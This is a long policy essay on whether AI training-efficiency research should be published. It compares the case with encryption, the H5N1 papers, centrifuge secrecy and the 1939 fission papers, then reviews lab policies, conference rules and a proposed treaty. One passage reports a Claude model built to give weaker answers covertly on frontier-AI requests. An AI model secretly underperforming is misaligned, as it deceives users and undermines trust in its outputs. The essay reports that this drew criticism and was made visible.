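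Encryption protects whoever uses it. A shop that encrypts card numbers is safer whatever other people do with the same cipher. A criminal can use the cipher to hide from the police, but not to read the shop's data. A cheaper training method gives its users more ability, and whether anyone is safer depends on what they do with it. A hospital and a ransomware gang can both use the method to train a better model, and the gang can use its model against the hospital.

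Compression comes closest to protecting people the way encryption does. Somebody who can run a good model on a home computer doesn't have to send private letters or medical questions to a company, and this protection doesn't depend on how anyone else uses the technique. Low-communication training can similarly keep data with its owners, but few organisations would use it for that. A faster general training algorithm doesn't protect anyone by itself. Researchers who cite cryptography as a precedent should therefore be able to say whom their method protects and how.

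The controls also differ in what the public gets when they are weakened. Strong public ciphers took away some of the NSA's ability to read messages, but they made everyone who used them more secure. A training method that weakens a compute threshold or a cluster registry costs the public a safeguard and may not provide another. The case for the compute controls is weaker if they mainly serve one government's commercial or military interests, as critics say chip export controls do. Officials also defended surveillance as a protection for the public, and many people came to think that encryption was worth more.

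Timing makes the comparison harder for efficiency research at the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves roughly seven months to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption, and many organisations will take longer. A method that doubles efficiency could bring future AI abilities forward by more than seven months. A large efficiency gain published during that period could help other developers train models that find the undisclosed weaknesses before the replacements are in place.

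## What did the disputes over virus research and uranium enrichment show?

Unlike a strong cipher, which protects whoever uses it, instructions for making a virus more contagious can harm people who never read them. In 2011 and 2012, biologists and security experts argued over whether to publish two papers of this kind. Nuclear physicists had faced a similar choice in 1939, when a few of them tried to keep the first results on chain reactions out of the journals. Uranium enrichment is the closest parallel to efficiency research, because a new method let engineers enrich uranium in a modest building instead of an enormous factory.

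### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that these people had probably caught it from birds, because it did not spread between humans. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether that could change. With money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), both altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in place of people in flu experiments. Kawaoka's version was a hybrid with another flu virus and killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

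Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and each group sent a paper to a leading journal. An expert panel had earlier looked closely at the laboratory safety of such work. But Robert Webster, a panel member, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface".

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed the H5N1 papers and voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no legal power to enforce this. It wanted the papers to warn the world that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but not to explain how to make it do so.

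Fouchier thought health officials needed the details so that they could act aggressively to stamp out an outbreak if they found the same mutations in wild viruses. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he also thought terrorists had much easier options.

In March 2012 the board changed its advice after receiving revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. Members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority did not think the revised papers would let anyone misuse the research in the near term. They expected the findings to help officials monitor flu and feared that other countries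 would cooperate less if the United States appeared to censor health information.

The six dissenters concluded that the same Fouchier manuscript did describe a virus that was both deadly and contagious. They also doubted that officials could use the findings soon, because surveillance was too weak to catch such a virus before it spread. If 18 advisers with a classified briefing could disagree this much about one finished paper, a researcher who develops a training method can hardly be confident about what other people will do with it.

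Redaction was also impractical because nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details only to people with a legitimate need for them. So the choice was closer to publishing everything or nothing than the board had hoped. The US government accepted the new advice in April, and *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June, about six months after the board first voted to hold back the details.

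### An export licence for a manuscript

Many officials in the Dutch government wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law for the purpose, so they turned to export controls meant to stop the spread of weapons. European Union rules required a licence to export sensitive life-sciences technology but exempted fundamental research.

Fouchier claimed the exemption and at first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He then applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012).

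Erasmus Medical Center still wanted a court to reject the principle that such studies need a licence. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, which meant that similar studies would need one too. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no grounds for complaint.

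The appeal court therefore did not decide whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government could demand a licence. American courts had left similar questions undecided when they dropped the disputes over encryption code. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped to write a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, discussed the consequences in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said most people assumed that scientists still had to ask for a licence. He found it unclear how the rule applied to a Dutch journal that anyone abroad could read online, and thought it a bit ridiculous to require a licence for a conference talk or an email.

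Even a single experiment was hard to classify as fundamental or applied. Van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier called his research fundamental in some places and in others described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. An efficiency paper is also both fundamental and applied. A new outer optimiser for DiLoCo contributes to the theory of training and is also a tool that a company can use the week it is published.

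Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the code of conduct. Van der Bruggen did not think this made Fouchier a hypocrite, because a code gets people to think about a problem but doesn't settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable. Van der Bruggen and other experts proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult during a project. The government rejected the idea in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

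### Control moves from papers to grants

The NSABB concluded that reviewers should deal with risky projects early, because a finished manuscript leaves them few good choices. Most American rules since then have applied to research funding.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on "dual-use research of concern" | Funders review work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins if they expect any of seven risky results |
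| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
| 2017 | Review framework | The health department reviews proposals likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and ends its pause |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | All agencies get a single policy with a broader definition, due to take effect a year later |
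| May 2025 | Executive order | President Trump suspends funding and orders a replacement policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and sets up an independent review body for borderline cases |

Flu researchers had also acted on their own. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They planned to wait 60 days but waited a year. The government's pause in 2014 followed accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at its own laboratories. None of those accidents involved research to enhance a virus.

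The rules have been unstable lately. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, after institutions had prepared for it. The White House then missed its own deadline for a replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement appeared more than ten months late.

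*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists who apply for federal money to state in writing whether their work could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy as a shift in focus from a list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. An independent body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation on an uncertain case. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. They have until January 2027 to set up their own review panels, and potentially dangerous work remains suspended until agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists.

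Two features of the policy are relevant to AI. The drafters did not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Restrictions otherwise begin when somebody proposes to make the agent. The drafters also left publication mostly to the journals, which "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. After 15 years of argument, American officials mainly control funding and laboratories, and hardly control papers at all.

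There is little **evidence that review works**, though oversight did change a few experiments. Epstein reports that the health department reviewed only four proposals under the 2017 framework in seven years. It approved two after changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, funded the less risky part of a third, and rejected the fourth. The 2014 pause had already delayed the first two by more than three years.

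It may have missed many more. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pathogen of this kind. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same place, but these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between dozens of institutions and four proposals. No published study seems to have measured whether any of these rules reduced the chance of an accident or an attack. Such events are so rare that a decade without one would prove little about whether the rules worked.

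### Uranium plants that shrank

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with a little of the lighter uranium-235 needed for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that producing material for the core is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Governments that want to stop the spread of weapons have therefore concentrated on that step.

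During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Gas centrifuges, which separate the two forms of uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed, made much smaller plants possible. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, who describes a centrifuge plant from the 1960s that would fit in a school cafeteria. A few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year.

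An intelligence agency could find a diffusion plant by looking for an enormous building with an enormous power supply. Centrifuge plants were harder to find because they needed neither. Low-communication training and better algorithms could similarly make AI training harder to detect, though so far only for models well behind the frontier.

In February 1960 Union Carbide, the contractor that managed the Oak Ridge laboratory, concluded that a country could build a small secret centrifuge plant without too much difficulty. The leading centrifuge researchers were in West Germany and the Netherlands, and their work was unclassified. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission realised that American secrecy would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing.

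The Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the commission's chairman, John McCone, therefore asked the allies to classify new centrifuge work. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that McCone doubted anyone could control the technology but thought it "worth trying". The German government worried that sudden secrecy would make its neighbours suspect a weapons programme. Still, the American, British, Dutch and West German governments reached an informal agreement in 1960 and 1961. The talks also drew attention to the centrifuge, because news of them leaked to a trade publication and then to the *New York Times*.

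The agreement covered future improvements, but British experts pointed out that engineers could already build inefficient centrifuges from published research. Some of the best knowledge had also spread through one person, Gernot Zippe. As an Austrian prisoner of war, he had helped the Soviet Union develop a simpler and more reliable centrifuge, and after his release he reproduced it from memory in Virginia. Using his results, a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people built a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months.

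In 1964, the contractor Union Carbide estimated how long a country would need to build an enrichment plant on its own. A highly industrial country would need eight years, or five if it had some knowledge of American progress. A country with a moderate industrial base would need about nine years, or about seven with that knowledge. By this estimate, secrecy would delay a country by two or three years, somewhat longer than a plausible guess for the delay from keeping DiLoCo secret. The estimate was a forecast by engineers and was never cleanly tested.

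At the end of 1966, only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Limiting access in the United States did not stop the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan from stealing centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, an American ally, in the mid-1970s. Pakistan built the bomb, and Khan's network later passed the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

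Drawing on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He also argues that a secret programme is extremely hard to detect. According to MIT News, he found that existing policies would not have stopped past programmes. Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to why countries seek nuclear weapons.

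Khan's career partly supports the case for supply controls. Even with stolen designs, his organisation had to buy equipment abroad through secret networks, which suggests that access to parts still mattered to a country in a hurry. Controls that can't stop a determined state can still be worth having if they delay it by a few years. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins accepts Kemp's case for a new balance between supply controls and work on motives, but he doubts that one article will settle a question that has divided American experts since 1945.

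Kemp's alternative is much harder to apply to AI. Most governments have decided they are better off without nuclear weapons, and treaties and alliances can strengthen that decision, but nearly every government and company wants cheaper AI. Officials could try to discourage particular uses, such as designing weapons, but they can't expect many developers to give up the general ability. If supply controls on compute fail, governments therefore have fewer other ways to limit AI than they have for nuclear weapons.

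### The fission papers

In nuclear fission, a uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If enough of them do, the result is a chain reaction, which can be used to generate electricity or make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such reactions since 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. When he learned in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

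The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs the uranium dispute from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). When Leo Szilard proposed keeping fission research secret, Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, first responded "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and secrecy was contrary to scientific morality. But in March 1939, after both men had found that fission releases neutrons and German troops had marched into Prague, Fermi accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

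A group in Washington also promised to hold back future papers. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft offered support from Britain, where people expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, and cooperating laboratories would circulate the results privately.

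The only other group in the world doing experiments like Columbia's was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Joliot was asked to withhold further results, but on 7 April he gave a final refusal. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and did not expect everyone to respect an unprecedented pact. His team also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had published the same discovery first. Szilard had also promised Joliot a telegram in February but did not send it until the end of March.

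The Americans then released their papers too. Later that month the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart judges that the effort to withhold publication came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

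Szilard kept pressing for secrecy in early 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he kept the finding secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to.

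The decisive change came in June, as France fell. Two physicists at Berkeley had published a result that pointed towards plutonium without realising its connection with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him fission papers before publication. He planned to have the withheld papers published eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks, and without any government involvement, the journals had stopped printing sensitive work on fission.

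Weart thinks the silence about carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Fermi's figure could have corrected them. This is the best evidence that withholding one result ever mattered, but the effect depended on a German mistake that nobody in America could have foreseen. The silence helped to ensure that the United States built a bomb first, but it didn't stop anyone from building one.

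### When restraint holds

In 1939 Joliot's refusal alone was enough to undo the pact. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time, and a hundred groups almost never will. A pact therefore almost has to involve a small number of researchers, and machine learning as a whole has far too many. Perhaps a dozen groups can test low-communication training on a big model, but some of them, like Joliot, have a commercial reason to publish, including companies such as Prime Intellect whose business depends on spreading the method.

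An early agreement to withhold results was possible with fission, and Szilard missed it by a few weeks. The NSABB was too late for one, because Fouchier had described his result in Malta before it met. The centrifuge agreement came after the basic designs were public, so it could only protect improvements. Low-communication training is at the same stage as centrifuges were then, since DiLoCo and working code for it are already public.

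The carbon story suggests that improvements can still be worth protecting. Fermi's secret measurement was difficult to repeat, and some of the other teams got it wrong. The nearest equivalent in efficiency research is a finding about whether a known method works at frontier scale, and with what settings. Rivals can work this out for themselves only with an expensive training run, so withholding the finding may delay them more than withholding the original idea would.

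Physicists accepted censorship once they had a shared enemy. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt they were "essentially on a war basis". Efficiency researchers work in many countries and don't agree on whom to keep their methods from. Some American companies might accept secrecy as a way to stay ahead of China, but DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, much as Joliot did. Keeping methods secret from a rival country would also not restrain the companies that keep the secrets.

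**A shared funder** can also provide some restraint in peacetime. NIH paid for both H5N1 studies, and the government could pause a whole line of research by withholding grants. It cannot do this to privately funded virologists, whom the 2026 policy only encourages to follow equivalent procedures. Private companies pay for most large-scale AI training, so a condition on public grants would mainly restrict university researchers and would not bind the best-equipped developers.

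Restraint also needs **a clear boundary** around the work it covers. Breit could ask for every paper on uranium fission, but even then the Berkeley physicists did not realize that this covered their result. Virologists have had more trouble defining the boundary. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, argued over whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Epstein points out that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required special review.

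"Efficiency research" would be an even worse category because it includes much of ordinary machine learning, from better optimisers to tidier code. A narrower rule could cover, for example, results on training across separate sites above a stated model size. Authors and editors could apply that rule fairly easily, but it would miss a general improvement that turned out to matter more, as the Berkeley paper nearly did.

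## Which publication rules do laboratories, conferences and governments apply or propose?

American export law generally doesn't restrict published papers, so whether an efficiency paper is published depends mostly on the author's employer. A few laboratories have written rules. Conferences ask authors about harm, usually after the paper is online. MIRI researchers want an international agreement that would ban publishing some efficiency methods.

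### What the laboratories have put in writing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter has no test for which results to hold back, so an OpenAI engineer could not have used it to decide whether to publish a new training method.

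*Our principles* (2026), which OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, published in April 2026, lists five newer principles, none of which concerns the publication of research. Altman accepts that the company may sometimes have to restrict users' freedom in order to make society more resilient. But he wants new technology to drive the cost of AI infrastructure "way down", and he now thinks OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced. So if OpenAI keeps its efficiency methods private, it is probably not because it considers cheaper AI dangerous.

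MIRI adopted a much stricter rule in 2018, when it made most of its research private by default. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 update* (2018) that it is hard to predict what a basic insight will lead to. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number, guarantees a limit on errors but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventors could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory might have seemed just as harmless, yet it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

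Soares had other reasons too. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing they said would be shared. He also doubted that many outsiders would benefit from half-finished ideas, which take a lot of time to write up.

The worry about capabilities applies even more strongly to efficiency research than to MIRI's theoretical work, because a cheaper training method would clearly help developers. The argument about half-finished ideas hardly applies to efficiency research.

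Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment would at least produce data on what happens when a research organisation takes such a step.

MIRI reported in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research directions it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". Most of the work was private at the time and outsiders still have not seen it, so they can't judge whether secrecy contributed to the failure. By 2024, MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

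The policy also made MIRI harder to hold accountable. During its 2025 fundraiser, someone asked for at least a cost breakdown of any projects too dangerous to describe. An employee replied that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but that this was not why it didn't publish full lists of its outputs and spending.

Anthropic has the written policy that most clearly covers efficiency research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. The first, capabilities research, makes AI better at tasks in general and explicitly includes work that makes language models more efficient. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. The other two areas are methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and studies of whether those methods work.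 Anthropic has published a good deal in both, including methods with obvious commercial value.

Anthropic's policy has a gap because the company's stated concern is the speed of AI progress. A low-communication method could make a compute threshold much harder to enforce while leaving that speed almost unchanged. None of these laboratory policies mentions damage to governance as a reason to hold back a paper.

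Google DeepMind's rules are known mainly from press reports. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or show weaknesses in its Gemini model. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

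Despite these restrictions, the company published Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026, a method that lets distant sites continue a training run when some of them drop out. Nobody outside Google knows whether the embargo delayed the paper. A reviewer checking for competitive harm would ask whether a method helps OpenAI, and might never consider whether it undermines a cluster registry.

Six months is also an awkward length for protecting governance. In the earlier example of a popular problem, another team publishes the same method after four months on average. The chance that somebody does so during a six-month embargo is

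1 − e^(−6/4) ≈ 78%

For the neglected problem, where the average is five years, the chance is only about 10%. The embargo is therefore likely to fail for the popular method, and it gives up most of the available delay for the neglected one. A government could rarely change a law in six months, though that much time can be worth a lot to a company with a product to launch.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

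A company will keep quiet about cheap training methods whether it fears faster AI progress or its competitors, so outsiders can learn more about its motives from how it treats embarrassing information. Concern about dangerous capabilities gives a company little reason to hide its model's ordinary weaknesses, so the reluctance to disclose them that former DeepMind scientists described looks commercial.

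Anthropic can use an unpublished efficiency method to train its next model, so withholding it doesn't necessarily slow progress at the frontier. Anthropic's safety motive may be entirely sincere, but its policy would look much the same if it were protecting its business. MIRI doesn't sell AI models, so it gained no obvious commercial advantage from its secrecy.

This ambiguity caused a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A company that withholds its training methods has a new problem if it sells a model that can help customers work out similar ones. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Fortune, 2026) describes Anthropic's first solution. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large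 models. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy made it much easier to believe that talk of AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became more unequal. Anthropic apologised for the secrecy and made the limits visible to users but did not remove them.

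The change answered the complaint about deception, which was the easier one to fix. Howard's objection remains unanswered, and it also applies to unpublished papers. A laboratory could answer it only by limiting its own use of the methods it withholds, or by letting an independent party check how it uses them.

Anthropic and OpenAI had recently promised outside evaluators a good deal of freedom. But both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Stan's summary of the report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish* (2026), cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. The companies were particularly worried that evaluators working inside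 their offices could take secrets to a rival. One idea was to ban evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports but usually removed confidential details. It said evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

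Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing power and training.

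A regulator would also need those details to judge how quickly efficiency is improving. METR could in principle report that a company now needs half as much computation for the same result without revealing how the company achieved this. Such a finding might still interest competitors, so whether METR will be free to report it is a good test of the new arrangement.

### How much do companies still publish?

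A study posted in July 2026 by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues found that many valuable AI start-ups publish almost nothing. The team identified all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025, then searched for papers with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role. The blog Roughly Daily reprints much of the journal *Science*'s report on the results.

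More than half of the 317 companies had never produced such a paper. Together, the companies had produced 2,077, and they accounted for only about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

Commercial incentives explain much of this. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but another researcher doubted that anyone pays Google to use the design.

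The figures don't show that companies have stopped sharing methods. Ioannidis's team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Many unicorns also sell products built on other companies' models and may have no training methods to publish. The study counts papers over almost three decades, so its main figure doesn't measure a decline.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives better evidence of a decline in openness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. Companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, so academic openness does little to make up for what companies withhold.

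Less disclosure slows the spread of efficiency methods, but it also makes compute thresholds harder to check. An outsider who knows how many weights a model has and how many word-pieces it was trained on can estimate its training computation by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. Without those numbers, the outsider needs other evidence, such as the size of the company's data centres. Researchers can still make such estimates, according to Stanford HAI, but they can't easily tell whether a company got a better model from more computation or from a better method.

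Secrecy is also far from universal. Ioannidis's team found that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones. Leading Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their models, and DeepSeek describes its training methods in detail. A researcher who holds back an efficiency method therefore can't assume that every frontier developer is doing the same.

### What conferences ask for

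The main machine-learning conferences ask authors to think about harm, but they rarely refuse a paper because of it. In 2020, NeurIPS began to require a statement about each paper's broader impact. A year later the organisers replaced it with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. Reviewers can also send a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. ICML requires an impact statement but has offered authors a standard sentence to use if they see nothing that needs special discussion.

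Efficiency papers largely escape these requirements. In their guidance for the 2025 checklist, the NeurIPS organisers asked authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, but said they need not mention that a general algorithm for training neural networks could help somebody make deepfakes faster. A new outer optimiser for DiLoCo would fit that exception well. The NeurIPS code of ethics covers harms such as surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage, but not the weakening of a government's ability to oversee AI. Researchers who publish efficiency work can honestly list lower energy use as a benefit without mentioning any effect on oversight.

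Authors who consider governance can still reach a convenient conclusion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, ends with an impact statement in which Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, acknowledges that governments could misuse his proposals and that people could read them as a guide to evading the rules. He concludes that his counterfactual impact on these risks is small enough for the benefits to outweigh them. He may well be right, but he doesn't explain how much of the benefit would have happened without him. Researchers could use the same reasoning to justify publishing almost any efficiency paper.

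Conference review also comes too late to keep a method secret, because researchers commonly post their papers online before reviewers read them. Organisers could easily add a question about governance to their forms. The question would make more authors think about the problem, and perhaps warn a regulator, but it would not stop anyone from using the method.

### A treaty against efficiency research

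The most direct proposal to restrict efficiency research is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a group of countries led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think such AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. The countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and an international body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

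A fixed limit on training would not stop progress by itself. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, after four years a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP does today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research that produces these gains. They think large gains are possible because people learn from far less data than current AI models need. They also point out that governments would find it much harder to prevent dangerous training if it needed only a few chips or could use many small groups of chips in different places.

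Article VIII of the draft restricts research only if it would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds of restricted research. One is better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its abilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. Another is distributed or decentralised training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, along with methods designed to get around the limits on computation. The other two are advances in AI chip manufacturing and in AI chip design. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

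An international office would divide restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and make it available to the office for review, and they would prohibit "banned" research. They would also have to stop people from helping with banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

*Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a broader version of the text. It leaves out the words "dramatically" and "significantly" and covers the efficiency of using AI as well as training it. The table compares how the two versions might apply to the main kinds of efficiency research.

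| Research | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Low-communication training | Restricted if it would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities | Restricted, because it is a distributed training method |
| Better general training algorithms | Restricted if they save a dramatic amount of computation | Restricted if they make frontier development more efficient at all |
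| Quantising a finished model | Unclear, because the text covers training but the commentary also mentions inference | Probably restricted if quantisation counts as part of creating the model |

### The nuclear model

Scher and colleagues base Article VIII partly on American nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. Officials can then release parts of it. Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

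This differs from the Invention Secrecy Act, under which an official has to issue an order for a particular patent application. Under Article VIII, researchers would similarly have to know the rules before they began, and the new office would answer their questions about borderline cases. Governments would also need a secure way for people to report restricted discoveries made by accident.

The draft also cites some gentler precedents. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries set up a centre in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would not have to sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty might need something similar.

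The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. The American government had paid for most of the important nuclear research and already held the secrets when Congress passed the 1946 law. Private companies and universities developed modern AI, and DiLoCo and the Transformer are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is challenging once the know-how has spread. A treaty could still slow new discoveries, but the centrifuge agreement of 1960 shows how much can remain public when countries classify only the improvements.

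### Objections to Article VIII

**Free speech** would be a serious obstacle in the United States. The courts have never settled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. They came close in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. The cases about encryption code also ended without a final answer. A treaty can't settle the matter because it can't override the Constitution.

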